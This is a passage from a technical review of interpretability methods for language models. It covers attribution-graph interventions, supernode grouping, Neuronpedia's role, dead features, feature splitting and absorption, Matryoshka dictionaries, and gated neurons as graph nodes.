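| Texas | Dallas | 6 | 4 to 20 |
| preposition followed by place name | is | 2 | 18 and 19 |
| capital cities / say a capital city | is | 4 | 7 to 21 |

The "cities" feature belongs to the last group. Another feature, in layer 20, is active on both "Dallas" and "is", so it has two nodes. Only the node on "Dallas" is in the Texas group.

The graph suggests that the model first identifies the state and then its capital. To test this, Hanna and colleagues made a second graph with Oakland in place of Dallas and found the California features in it. When they replaced the Texas features with these, the answer changed to "Sacramento". They made the change in layers 16 to 21 because a range that ended earlier would have left out some of the features.

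At first, users had to write code for such tests, specifying each feature's layer, token, number and new value. In August 2025, Lin announced that users could run the tests from Neuronpedia's graph page. Suppressing the Texas group there made the model answer "Albany", the capital of New York, and suppressing the "capital" group made it answer "Texas". In both cases the model seems to have lost one step and kept the other.

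Lin considers this strong evidence for the two-step explanation, though not proof. It is weaker evidence about the shortcut paths, because negative steering pushes the model away from Texas instead of just removing the Texas features. The answer "Albany" therefore doesn't show how well the model could have answered using the shortcuts alone.

### Grouping features into supernodes

A supernode is a group of nodes in the subgraph pane. Researchers need them because sparse training often splits a concept into several narrow features whose differences may not matter on a given prompt.

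In the graph for the fictional National Digital Analytics Group, three features are active on "Digital". They respond to the word in different cases and contexts, but only its first letter matters here, and all three have positive edges to the same later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat them as one unit.

Researchers group features that are active in similar contexts, promote similar tokens, or have similar connections in the graph, depending on the claim they want to test. They generally want the features in a group to strengthen one another and to push later nodes in the same direction.

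Automatic clustering was not enough to group the features, because decoder vectors and connections each capture only one kind of similarity. The group for "Michael Jordan" includes features for the name "Michael", an early feature for the full name, features for other celebrities, and features that also respond to unrelated things. These features share a role on this prompt. On a prompt about a different Michael, a researcher would have reason to separate them.

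An early version of *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) supports this view. It groups features by how they behave on related prompts. The tokens on which features peaked were 2.3 times as consistent within these groups as within groups based on geometry. But this measure favours the method because it also depends on how features behave.

Manual grouping takes time and leaves out much of the graph. In the 15 annotated graphs that Patel and colleagues used for comparison, people had grouped about 34 features per graph into six or seven supernodes. Their automated pipeline received graphs with roughly 585 features each. When it processed all of them, it grouped 208 into only about eight supernodes, so most of the additional features fitted into existing groups. The human-made diagrams may therefore omit many features without missing many concepts.

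Supernodes also make it harder to tell whether two prompts use the same mechanism, as Ameisen and colleagues point out. Both prompts may use a "Texas" group but activate different features in it.

### How Neuronpedia took in graphs

Ameisen and colleagues released the interface's code along with their method in March 2025. Two months later, Anthropic's *Open source circuit tracing* (2025) announced the circuit-tracer library and a version of the interface on Neuronpedia, where anyone could enter a prompt and get a graph in a few seconds. Users had generated almost 5,000 graphs by 13 June and over 7,000 by August, so most of the graphs made by August came from the first two weeks.

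Neuronpedia already hosted dashboards for Google DeepMind's Gemma 2 2B transcoders, which circuit-tracer used, so the feature pane could show these instead of new pages. The graphs needed a new file format, which Lin based on Anthropic's. Researchers can use it to upload graphs made with other software or from other models. Goodfire contributed a graph for GPT-2 small, and EleutherAI contributed one for a four-layer model.

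Other tools now depend on these formats. People who train their own transcoders for circuit-tracer have to upload the examples that activate each feature most strongly, in Neuronpedia's format. In April 2026, Lin and colleagues described a community tool that loads any Neuronpedia-compatible graph and looks for recurring patterns of connections, using a technique from systems biology.

Supporting attention required more changes. Graphs that include Lorsa heads, which are sparse replacements for attention heads, show these heads as triangles and transcoder features as circles. The two kinds of node need separate sets of dashboards, because an attention dashboard must also show which earlier tokens a head reads from. Neuronpedia added a field to its graph format to point to the second set. The connections pane shows the features that explain a Lorsa head's attention.

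Neuronpedia has since added dashboards for ordinary attention heads. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models, using a tool from Anthropic. Users can search for heads by behaviour, for example to find induction heads.

Neuronpedia also built a viewer for a small OpenAI model that writes Python. Most of the model's weights are zero by design, so the viewer can draw the connections between its neurons and the residual stream directly. Positive and negative activations both carry meaning in this model, so the dashboard Lin and colleagues made shows them side by side. One neuron's strongest positive activations are on the keyword "for" and its strongest negative ones are on the function "sorted". Lin and colleagues also wrote a new labelling prompt because the existing ones gave vague labels such as "snippets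 of code". They advise caution in using the viewer for research because they have not fully validated it.

### Extending the interface and relying on one site

Draye and colleagues found Neuronpedia very useful but difficult to extend and to integrate into research workflows. For CLT-Forge, they wrote their own interface in Python, using the Dash framework. It shows the same kinds of feature information as Neuronpedia and lets users group features, connect the groups and intervene on them. They still use circuit-tracer to compute the graphs and the effects of interventions.

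Lin had acknowledged the problem when releasing Neuronpedia's code in 2025, writing that the site needed restructuring before people unfamiliar with the code could easily extend it. Until then, Neuronpedia's own team would do most of the work of adding new methods, and its engineering time limited how many research groups it could work with. Open code has eased this limit, but Draye and colleagues made their complaint a year later.

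Many researchers still depend on a single site, Neuronpedia. Its *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) lists Decode Research as the operator and Lin as the main contributor. Hanna and colleagues link to their annotated graphs on Neuronpedia, and the URLs store the pinned nodes and groups. If the site closed or changed how it numbers features, those links would no longer show the annotated graphs.

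Open code can limit the damage when a tool loses its maintainer. McDougall announced on the *sae-vis* page that active maintenance was ending so that he could focus on work, and noted that some users might prefer SAELens, which uses a modified copy of the code. Researchers can likewise run circuit-tracer's interface on their own computers, or host a copy of Neuronpedia with its public data. Neuronpedia's computing power would be harder to replace, since the site was running more than 20 models for its users in June 2026.

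## Dead features, feature splitting and feature absorption

SAE training often produces flawed features. Some are dead, meaning they almost never activate. One concept can split into many narrow features as the dictionary grows. A general feature can also fail to activate on cases it should cover because narrower features have absorbed them. Transcoders, crosscoders and CLTs are also trained to keep few features active, so we should expect them to have the same faults. The evidence for this is good for dead features and much weaker for absorption.

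### How features die

When Bricken and colleagues trained very wide SAEs in 2023, most of the features fell in a cluster that activated extremely rarely and had no obvious meaning. In a replication, Nanda found that the encoder vectors in this cluster all pointed in nearly the same direction, even across separate training runs, while the decoder vectors looked random.

Anthropic proposed an explanation in February 2024. A feature starts with an arbitrary decoder direction. If that direction does not help the reconstruction, training lowers the feature's activation whenever it activates, and its weights shrink towards zero on most neurons, but not on the few that are weakly active on all text. Because these SAEs subtract a constant from the activations before encoding them, weights on these few neurons can act like a lower bias, which keeps the feature off. On this account, the L1 penalty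 turns features off before they find a useful direction, and the odd shared direction is a side effect.

A ReLU feature that is inactive on all text gets no gradient from the ordinary loss, so it stays dead. A dead feature wastes more weights in a CLT than in an SAE because CLT features have many decoder vectors. In the CLT for Llama-3.2-1B, a dead feature takes up about 19,500 weights on average, compared with about 4,100 in an SAE on the same model.

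### Bringing dead features back

Bricken and colleagues tried to revive dead features by resampling them. At a few points during training, they gave these features new weights aimed at inputs that the SAE reconstructed badly. Anthropic reported in January 2024 that even with resampling, more than half the features in a very large SAE could still be dead.

The same report introduced ghost gradients, an additional loss term that makes the dead features try to reconstruct whatever the live ones missed. In the two-dimensional SAE with four features, the token's reconstruction was off by (0.4, 0.3). Suppose feature 2, which points up and had an input of −0.1 to its activation function, counts as dead because it has not activated for 2 million tokens. The method works as follows:

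1. It replaces ReLU with an exponential for the dead features only, so feature 2 gets an activation of about 0.9 instead of 0.
2. It scales the dead features' combined output to half the length of the error. The error has length 0.5, so feature 2 contributes (0, 0.25).
3. It compares this output with the error (0.4, 0.3), rescales the squared difference to the size of the ordinary reconstruction loss, and adds it to the total.

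The gradient of this term turns feature 2's decoder vector towards (0.4, 0.3) and raises that feature's activation, because 0.25 is less than the missing 0.3. The exponential matters because its slope is never zero.

Ghost gradients left very few dead features, often none, but roughly doubled training compute. Anthropic argued that the extra compute was still worthwhile if the alternative was a larger SAE with half its features dead. A month later, Anthropic was less confident. A bug had marked every feature as dead at the start of training, and removing the bug made the training loss worse. The method had been a big improvement on one-layer models, but early experiments on larger models showed little difference.

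The AuxK loss, which OpenAI's researchers used for their TopK SAEs, is similar. It trains the dead features with the largest pre-activations to reconstruct the error left by the active features. It doesn't need an exponential, because TopK can select a feature for this loss no matter how rarely it selects that feature for the ordinary reconstruction.

Transcoders reuse this loss unchanged. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes TopK transcoders for every MLP of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained on a set of 10 billion tokens. Features that had not activated for 10 million tokens received an auxiliary loss with a coefficient of 1/32. The loss works whether a model reconstructs an MLP's input or predicts its output, because both leave a reconstruction error that dead features can be trained to reduce.

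Anthropic's January 2025 recipe relies on a pre-activation loss and the initial biases to prevent dead features, without resampling or ghost gradients. The loss gives inactive features a small push towards activating. Its coefficient is only 3 × 10⁻⁶, compared with around 10 to 20 for the sparsity penalty. It can be so small because, as Anthropic notes, the loss acts whenever a feature is inactive, which is nearly always. For a feature that is active on one token in 10,000, the pushes add up to about 0.03 for every token on which it activates.

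The starting biases make each feature active on a share of tokens equal to 10,000 divided by the size of the dictionary. With a million features, each one starts out active on 1% of tokens, much more often than it will be later. This gives gradients from the reconstruction error time to move the feature toward a useful direction.

| Method | What happens to a dead feature | Use in the successors |
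|---|---|---|
| Resampling | It gets new weights aimed at badly reconstructed inputs | Not in Anthropic's 2025 recipe |
| Ghost gradients | It learns to reconstruct the remaining error, using an exponential activation | Not in Anthropic's 2025 recipe |
| AuxK loss | It learns to reconstruct the remaining error, if its pre-activation is among the largest | Reused unchanged in TopK transcoders |
| Pre-activation loss | It gets a small push towards activating | Reused in crosscoders and CLTs |
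| Starting biases | Nothing, but fewer features die early | Reused in crosscoders and CLTs |

CLT-Forge is one example of this reuse. For their JumpReLU CLTs, Draye and colleagues follow the recipe's recommendations on initialisation and training.

In the joint report of August 2025, Lindsey and colleagues warn that the pre-activation loss can make a dictionary look better than it is, because it can keep features alive that contribute nothing meaningful to the computation. This is plausible because the loss does not depend on the reconstruction error, so it pushes a useless feature just as hard as a useful one. Resampling, ghost gradients and AuxK, by contrast, all direct dead features towards something the dictionary has failed to reconstruct. A low count of dead features is therefore weaker evidence of a good dictionary if this loss was used in training.

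The pre-activation loss doesn't always keep features alive, either. Zhuo and colleagues used it in their JumpReLU CLT for Qwen3-8B, which still had far more dead features than their TopK versions. This is only one training setup, but it suggests that other large CLTs trained with the loss may also have many dead features.

Lindsey and colleagues also recommend detecting dead features in CLTs with a running average of how often each feature activates. Training code often records only when each feature was last active, so a feature that activates once every few million tokens can count as alive. The running average shows a feature becoming less active before it dies. They track each layer separately because layers can behave very differently during training.

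Changing the target does not prevent dead features by itself. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, feature activation frequencies looked much the same for SAEs and skip transcoders when both were trained without any auxiliary loss.

### Feature splitting

A small dictionary may have one feature for punctuation marks, while a larger one has separate features for commas, full stops and question marks. The sparsity penalty favours separate features because the SAE can then represent a comma with one active feature instead of two, a general punctuation feature and another for whatever is specific to commas.

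In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied features that detect the first letter of a word. One SAE for Gemma 2 2B had one feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". To find such splits automatically, they trained a classifier on the best feature for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. They counted an added feature as part of a split if it raised the classifier's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) by more than 0.03. Splits were more common in SAEs with fewer active features.

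Chanin and colleagues do not think such a split is necessarily a problem, because both features are easy to recognise and together they cover the letter. It becomes a problem when the letter is split into many features. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) report in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that Leask and colleagues had found that when an SAE doubles in size, only a third of the larger SAE's features represent new concepts. The rest represent concepts similar to those in the smaller SAE, but more sparsely.

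The same pressure can also merge unrelated concepts into one feature. An SAE could represent ten colours and ten shapes with 20 features, two of which are active for each coloured shape, or with 100 features such as "red triangle", only one of which is active. Bussmann and colleagues call this merging feature composition.

The clearest evidence of splitting in a CLT comes from a test by Ameisen and colleagues, who wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". A general feature for saying "during" should have been active on all twelve, but each feature was active on only some of them, and the features became less general as the CLT got larger.

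The test used only twelve prompts for one word, and it does not prove that the narrow features are wrong. Ameisen and colleagues point out that each might represent a different kind of context in which one says "during". But a researcher who asks how the model chooses this word usually wants a more general answer. A smaller CLT would bring back more general features but capture less of the model's computation. On a single prompt, researchers can work around the problem by grouping such features into a supernode by hand.

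Feature splitting can also be mistaken for a property of the model. Lindsey and colleagues studied how models find a rhyme for "bent". The graphs contained features for words ending in "-ent", but also features that promote words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es". The researchers could not tell whether the model combines several approximate rules or has one good rhyming rule that the transcoder split into pieces.

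### Lost geometry

Sometimes the narrow features are pieces of a shape. Lindsey and colleagues call this shattering and give addition as an example. Kantamneni and colleagues present evidence that language models represent numbers along something like a helix, a curve that coils as the number grows, and that they add numbers using trigonometry.

A circle with ten positions shows how this can work. Each last digit corresponds to an angle, with 36 degrees per unit, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324 degrees. Adding the angles gives 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees. That is the position of 5, the last digit of 6 + 9. This works for every pair of digits, and numbers that are close together are also close on the circle.

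Attribution graphs do not seem to recover any of this. They contain lookup-table features, such as the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. There are 55 unordered pairs of last digits, so 55 such features would cover every case with only one active at a time. A dictionary like that can reproduce the model's outputs very well, but the list of features doesn't show that 6 lies between 5 and 7, or that all 55 cases follow from one rule.

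Lindsey and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, which rewards keeping information but not the geometry of the space that holds it. The same explanation applies to SAEs, since their loss has the same two parts, and none of the successors' new targets adds a reward for geometry. The lookup tables may not be only an artefact, though. Ameisen and colleagues note that Nikankin and colleagues had already identified similar heuristics for arithmetic. A model could also use a circle for some steps and rough rules for others.

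Future replacement models might directly represent multidimensional structures such as circles. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs, whose features are single vectors, with a design based on subspaces. In principle, a two-dimensional unit could represent a whole circle, which a one-dimensional unit cannot.

### Feature absorption

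Feature splitting divides a concept into recognisable pieces, whereas feature absorption leaves a general feature that looks right but is inactive on some of the cases it should cover. Chanin and colleagues named absorption and showed how sparsity causes it.

Take a model whose activation vectors have two entries. The first is 1 if a word starts with S, and the second is 1 if the word is "snake". The word "sand" then has the vector (1, 0), if we ignore its meaning, and "snake" has (1, 1). A sensible dictionary has one feature for each entry. But another dictionary reconstructs both words just as well:

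| | Separate features | After absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder of the S feature | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Decoder of the S feature | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Encoder of the snake feature | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Decoder of the snake feature | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Active on "sand" | S | S |
| Active on "snake" | S and snake | snake |
| Reconstruction of "sand" | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Reconstruction of "snake" | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

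After absorption, the snake feature writes "starts with S" as well as "snake", and the S feature has a negative weight that turns it off for this word. The reconstruction error is zero before and after absorption, but "snake" now needs one active feature instead of two. An L0 penalty therefore falls by $\lambda$ on every such token. An L1 penalty weighted by decoder length falls from $2\lambda$ to about $1.41\lambda$, because the snake feature's decoder vector is now (1, 1), which has length $\sqrt{2}$. TopK has no sparsity penalty to reduce, but absorption frees one of the $k$ active places for another feature.

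Merging the features works only because every "snake" starts with S. If the second entry stood for the animal in any language, the Spanish word "culebra" would have the vector (0, 1), and the merged feature would wrongly write (1, 1). Absorption therefore requires a hierarchy, in which the specific concept never occurs without the general one. Such hierarchies are common in language. For example, every comma is a punctuation mark and every sonnet is a poem.

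Chanin and colleagues tested this with four artificial concepts and an SAE that had four features. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them perfectly. The researchers then made one concept occur only together with another, more common one. The SAE absorbed the common concept into the rarer one's feature, as in the table, and still recovered the two independent concepts. Chanin and colleagues also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this setting, so better training would not remove it.

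Feature absorption happens in real models too. An SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B has a feature that looks like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it is inactive on the word "short". A different feature, for "short" in its various spellings, is active instead. Its cosine similarity with the direction for starting with S is only 0.12, about a fifth of the main feature's. But its activation is about five times as strong, so it contributes roughly as much of that direction as the main feature normally does.

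To check that the model uses this contribution, the researchers asked Gemma to spell the word's first letter and removed features one at a time. Removing the "short" feature had by far the largest effect. After they took the S direction out of that feature's decoder vector, removing the feature no longer had a significant effect. Anyone who relied on the S feature would have concluded that the model had no information about the first letter of "short".

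To measure how often this happens, they trained a linear classifier on the model's raw activations to recognise first letters, and looked for words that the classifier got right while all of the letter's main features were inactive. They counted such a word as absorbed if one other feature pointed at least slightly in the classifier's direction and had a clearly larger effect on the spelling than any other. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, whether it used L1, JumpReLU or TopK. Wider and sparser SAEs had more of it. The true rates are probably higher, because the test misses cases where several features share the absorbed direction or the main feature is only weakened.

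### Absorption with a different target

Nothing in the snake example depends on reconstructing the input. Suppose an MLP responds to words starting with S by writing a vector $\mathbf{u}$, and to "snake" by writing an additional vector $\mathbf{v}$. A transcoder can have an S feature that writes $\mathbf{u}$ and a snake feature that writes $\mathbf{v}$. It can also turn off the S feature on "snake" and let the snake feature write $\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v}$. The encoders are the same as before, the prediction is perfect both times, and the second version saves one active feature. Under an L1 penalty it is never worse, because

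$$\|\mathbf{u}+\mathbf{v}\|_2\le\|\mathbf{u}\|_2+\|\mathbf{v}\|_2$$

The two sides are equal only if the vectors point the same way. In a crosscoder or a CLT, the same merger is possible in every layer that the features write to. The incentive to merge comes from the sparsity penalty, not the target, so it should persist in all the successors. The only obvious exception is a concept that has no effect on the target. If first letters don't affect an MLP's output, for example, its transcoder doesn't need to represent them.

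*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* makes much the same argument, that a transcoder only changes the objective and can't fix inefficiencies in how SAEs learn features. It also has one of the few direct measurements. Using the first-letter test from SAEBench, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose found similar absorption in SAEs, transcoders and skip transcoders. At layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B, the SAE scored 36.3 ± 20.2 and the skip transcoder 28.6 ± 13.3, a difference well within the noise. The result fits the argument, but scores this noisy could hide a moderate difference in either direction.

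Some of the noise may come from applying an SAE test to transcoders. The test's classifier reads the whole residual stream, and much of the spelling information there could come from the token's embedding. A transcoder models only what one MLP adds to the stream, so it may lack a first-letter feature for reasons unrelated to absorption.

Published absorption rates for crosscoders and CLTs are hard to find. Ameisen and colleagues list absorption among the limitations of sparse models, including their own CLTs, and illustrate it with a feature for "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles". The "during" test can't measure absorption because it can't distinguish a general feature with gaps from one that has split completely.

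In *Sparse Transformer*, the transcoder's decoder vectors were closer to the model's true vectors than the SAE's were. Absorption would lower this similarity, since the merged vector (1, 1) has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with the true vector (0, 1). But other errors in a feature would lower it too, so the result is evidence for transcoders in general but doesn't show that they absorb less.

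Absorption may also be harder to detect in a transcoder. An SAE feature's encoder and decoder are expected to be similar, but absorption makes them differ. In the example, the S feature has the encoder (1, −1) and the decoder (1, 0). Chanin and colleagues suggest that researchers could use such mismatches to detect absorption, and perhaps to recover the hierarchy between concepts. A transcoder's encoder and decoder differ even without absorption, so a mismatch there is weak evidence of absorption.

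A newer version of the test may be easier to adapt. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* adds up how much each feature's output contributes to the classifier's direction. When the main features fall short, it counts whatever the others supply as absorption. It covers families of concepts as well as first letters. Chanin and colleagues' measure works only if removing a feature affects the spelling, so it fails after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, where attention has already moved the letter to another token. Adding up contributions doesn't depend on this, and researchers could do it separately for each layer of a crosscoder.

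In an attribution graph for a prompt about a snake, the merged feature still writes the S direction, so its edges to later features can be correct. But the node's label will probably be "snake", and a reader may not realise that the feature also represents the first letter. If someone uses the S feature's weights to describe how the model handles S words in general, the description will leave out "snake" and every other absorbed word.

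### Matryoshka dictionaries

The most widely tested remedy for absorption and splitting is to train several dictionaries inside one another, like Russian dolls. In a Matryoshka SAE, as Bussmann and colleagues define it, the first $m_1$ features must reconstruct the input on their own. The first $m_2$ features, which include the first $m_1$, must do so too, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss adds up the errors:

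$$\sum_{m\in\{m_1,\dots,m_n\}}\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{(m)}\|_2^2$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{(m)}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features. In the snake example, let the small dictionary contain only the S feature and the full one contain both features:

| On the word "snake" | Error of the small dictionary | Error of the full dictionary | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | 1 | 0 | 2 |
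| After absorption | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The small dictionary can't represent the snake part, and if the S feature is inactive, it misses the S part as well. Absorption now adds 1 to the error on every "snake" token and removes one active feature, so with an L0 penalty it lowers the loss only if $\lambda$ is greater than 1. Early features have to be useful without the later ones, which pushes them towards general concepts, while later features can specialise.

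On a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 features had one for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer activated on "Lily", which had its own feature. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features had both specific features and a general feature without such gaps.

Bussmann and colleagues then trained SAEs with 65,536 features on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, using five nested dictionaries, the smallest with 2,048 features. With 40 active features per token, the results were:

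| | BatchTopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka SAE also did better at isolating one concept from another, for example a person's gender from their profession. Its features were about as interpretable as the BatchTopK SAE's. On most measures it improved or stayed the same as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, while other designs often got worse. This is strong evidence that absorption comes from the objective and can be avoided in sparse dictionaries, although the absorption test covers only spelling.

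Training with the five nested dictionaries took about 50% longer. Reconstruction error was slightly higher because nesting reduces absorption, which lowers error for a given number of active features. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting does not guarantee the same useful features across training runs or sparsity levels.

This training overhead could be higher for a CLT, because summing the reconstruction across GPUs is already a bottleneck. Five nested reconstructions would need five such sums, if the code sums them the same way. Decoding would take little more compute, since each group of features needs decoding only once.

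In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues called for dictionaries that could hold concepts at several levels of a hierarchy, and mentioned Matryoshka SAEs as a possible answer. In August, Lindsey and colleagues still listed it as an open question whether Matryoshka training would give CLTs more interpretable features and graphs, and whether it could group related features automatically. Automatic grouping would replace some of the manual work of building supernodes.

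Later that year, McDougall and colleagues used Matryoshka training for the single-layer models in Gemma Scope 2, then used the nesting to build the larger crosscoders and CLTs. The early features of each single-layer model are the most general, so the first part of its dictionary makes a good starting point for a larger model. Simply joining these parts gave many duplicates, because features in different layers often represented the same concept. To leave room for more distinct concepts, the researchers went through the layers in order and, for each feature they chose, ruled out the most similar feature in each later layer. They measured similarity between the earlier feature's decoder vector and the later one's encoder vector.

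The figures of 0.05 and 0.49 come from SAEs on the residual stream, so they don't show how much absorption the same training would prevent in a transcoder or CLT. The nested design had the best graph scores in the comparison of SAEs on conversations, which is some evidence that nesting helps with graphs.

Some hierarchical SAEs would be harder to adapt to transcoders than Matryoshka SAEs. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses matching pursuit, a classical method that chooses one feature at a time and subtracts its contribution from the input before choosing the next. A transcoder's features write to the MLP's output, which is a different vector from the one its encoder reads, so their contributions can't be subtracted from the input in the same way. Each activation would also depend on the features chosen before it, but attribution graphs need a feature's input to be a simple sum. Matryoshka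 training changes only the loss, so the graph's edges are computed as before.

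## Reusing the tools without a learned dictionary

Splitting and absorption come from the training pressure to keep few features active. One way to avoid them is to train no dictionary and use the MLP's own neurons as the nodes of the graph. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues wrote that MLP neurons could replace their CLT while the attribution, pruning, interface and validation steps stayed the same. They still thought the CLT was worth training because it made circuits simpler and easier to interpret. In their tests, neurons with weak activations set to zero also did worse than transcoders on reconstruction and predictions. In 2026, several groups went back to neurons and got much better results.

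### Gated neurons as graph nodes

Most recent language models have gated neurons, which take two readings of the input vector instead of one:

$$a=\sigma(g)\,u,\qquad g=\mathbf{w}_{\text{gate}}\cdot\mathbf{x},\qquad u=\mathbf{w}_{\text{up}}\cdot\mathbf{x}$$

The function $\sigma$ is close to zero when $g$ is clearly negative and close to $g$ when $g$ is large. The neuron adds $a$ times a fixed output vector to the residual stream. Because $u$ can be positive or negative, the neuron sometimes adds this vector and sometimes subtracts it.

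For strong activations, $\sigma(g)$ is about $g$, so the activation is roughly a product, which one can rewrite as a difference of squares:

$$a\approx g\,u=\tfrac14\big[(u+g)^2-(u-g)^2\big]$$

If $g$ and $u$ are both 3, the activation is 9, all from the first square. If $g$ is still 3 but $u$ is −3, the activation is −9, all from the second. A strong positive activation therefore means the input matches $\mathbf{w}_{\text{up}}+\mathbf{w}_{\text{gate}}$, and a strong negative one means it matches $\mathbf{w}_{\text{gate}}-\mathbf{w}_{\text{up}}$.

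In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski treat each neuron as two features, one for positive activations and one for negative. They keep roughly the 50 strongest activations in a layer and set the rest to zero, so the MLP has the same form as a narrow TopK transcoder.

Edges need more care in neuron graphs because a gated neuron multiplies two sums, $g$ and $u$, while a transcoder feature's input is a plain sum of contributions. Suppose two sources each add 1 to both $g$ and $u$, so that the product is 4. Removing either source alone lowers the product to 1, so each seems to contribute 3, and the two together seem to contribute 6. Neuron graphs therefore use a modified backward pass, called RelP, with its own rule for dividing the credit, and their edges depend on that rule in a way that transcoder edges do not.

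In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a complete circuit-tracing pipeline on neurons and found them as sparse a basis as SAE features. Their result reverses the 2024 comparison on subject–verb agreement, in which neuron circuits needed far more nodes than SAE circuits. Shabalin and Piotrowski describe the new result more narrowly, as holding in some settings.

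### Transcoder features that copy a neuron

Shabalin and Piotrowski noticed that transcoder graphs and neuron graphs often contained nearly the same nodes. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of one neuron. They looked for such features in 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 27 billion parameters.

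In the late layers of the smallest Gemma model, neuron features made up 5.9% of the dictionary but 57.9% of all feature activations. In the largest, the figures were 37.1% and 82.8%. Neuron features' share of the dictionary rises with model size because larger models have more neurons while the transcoders stayed the same width. They account for most activations because they are, on average, active more than ten times as often as other features.

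Neuron features also made up at least 40% of graph nodes in the last third of the layers for every transcoder except one for Llama 3.2 1B, where the share was about 38%. However, a neuron feature is more selective than the neuron it matches. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature was active about a third as often as its neuron.

Two earlier findings turned out to involve neuron features. Other researchers had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18, which can be grouped by period, like the terms of a Fourier series. In three open transcoders, most of the features that write to the same small subspace match these neurons. When Shabalin and Piotrowski removed the contributions of the matching features, accuracy on addition fell from 94.3% to 30.6%. Removing those of less closely aligned features that write to the subspace had no strong effect. The other finding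 concerns character-counting features that the model uses to place line breaks. Of eight clear examples in Gemma 3 4B, seven followed the activity of a single neuron.

### Which features come back in a second training run

A feature that reflects something in the model ought to appear again if training starts from different random weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in this respect. They counted a feature as recurring if the other run had one with a similar encoder and decoder. The last two columns follow from their counts:

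| Dictionary size | Recurring features | Of these, neuron features | Share of neuron features that recur | Share of other features that recur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32k | 9,800 | 7,600 | 94% | 9% |
| 65k | 13,000 | 9,600 | 94% | 6% |
| 128k | 16,500 | 11,100 | 94% | 5% |
| 256k | 20,400 | 12,600 | 89% | 3% |
| 1M | 22,000 | 10,500 | 91% | 1% |

The largest dictionary is 32 times the size of the smallest but has only about twice as many recurring features. It has 22,000 of them, not many more than the 20,480 units available from the layer's neurons without training a dictionary, if each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately.

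The paper's abstract calls neuron features the only ones with a stable counterpart in the MLP. The table is less clear-cut, since at a million features slightly more than half of the recurring ones are not neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found many such features in JumpReLU transcoders but did not study them. A strict match also misses cases where two runs split the same concept at different points. Neuron features account for 13–25% of activations in these TopK transcoders, far below the figures for Gemma Scope.

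Other evidence supports the result of the recurrence test. In the Jacobian test of faithfulness, the transcoder's similarity to the real MLP was about 0.3. The neuron features alone also scored about 0.3, while all the other features together scored about 0.05. In a TopK transcoder, the encoders of the other features also stayed fairly close to their random starting values, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most live features moved far from their starting values, so this last argument is mainly against TopK.

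Shabalin and Piotrowski then started each encoder at a neuron's direction. After training, 92% of features resembled a neuron, up from 11%. Training also reached the same loss sooner and left fewer dead features. If features tend to stay where they start, however, the 92% reflects the starting point as much as the MLP.

The evidence on cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) is preliminary. In two open CLTs, the more a feature used its decoders for later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. Shabalin and Piotrowski suspect that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful to the model, which would fit the skipped steps that Lange and colleagues found. But a feature that correctly combines several neurons from different layers would also differ from each of them, so the correlation alone can't show whether the connections are unfaithful.

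### What neurons do worse

When Shabalin and Piotrowski used pruned neurons without correction, they reproduced the poor result of 2025. The reconstruction error was above 1, which is worse than always predicting the average vector. They then trained a single linear map on the pruned output, which brought the KL divergence below that of transcoders on several models, although the reconstruction error remained much higher. They concluded that part of what transcoders capture is irrelevant to the model's behaviour.

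The gap would probably shrink in a stricter comparison, because the linear map was trained partly on KL divergence itself, while transcoders are normally trained only on reconstruction. Transcoders can also improve when trained on KL divergence, as the fine-tuned skip transcoders for GPT-2 did.

Neurons also lack many narrow concepts, although they matched or beat all eight transcoders in the comparison on a standard set of sparse probing tasks. The exceptions in that set were tasks about particular two-word phrases, which almost never had a neuron of their own. Neurons in mixture-of-experts models do somewhat better because there are many more of them. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, neurons were active on the right phrase in 20.1% of cases.

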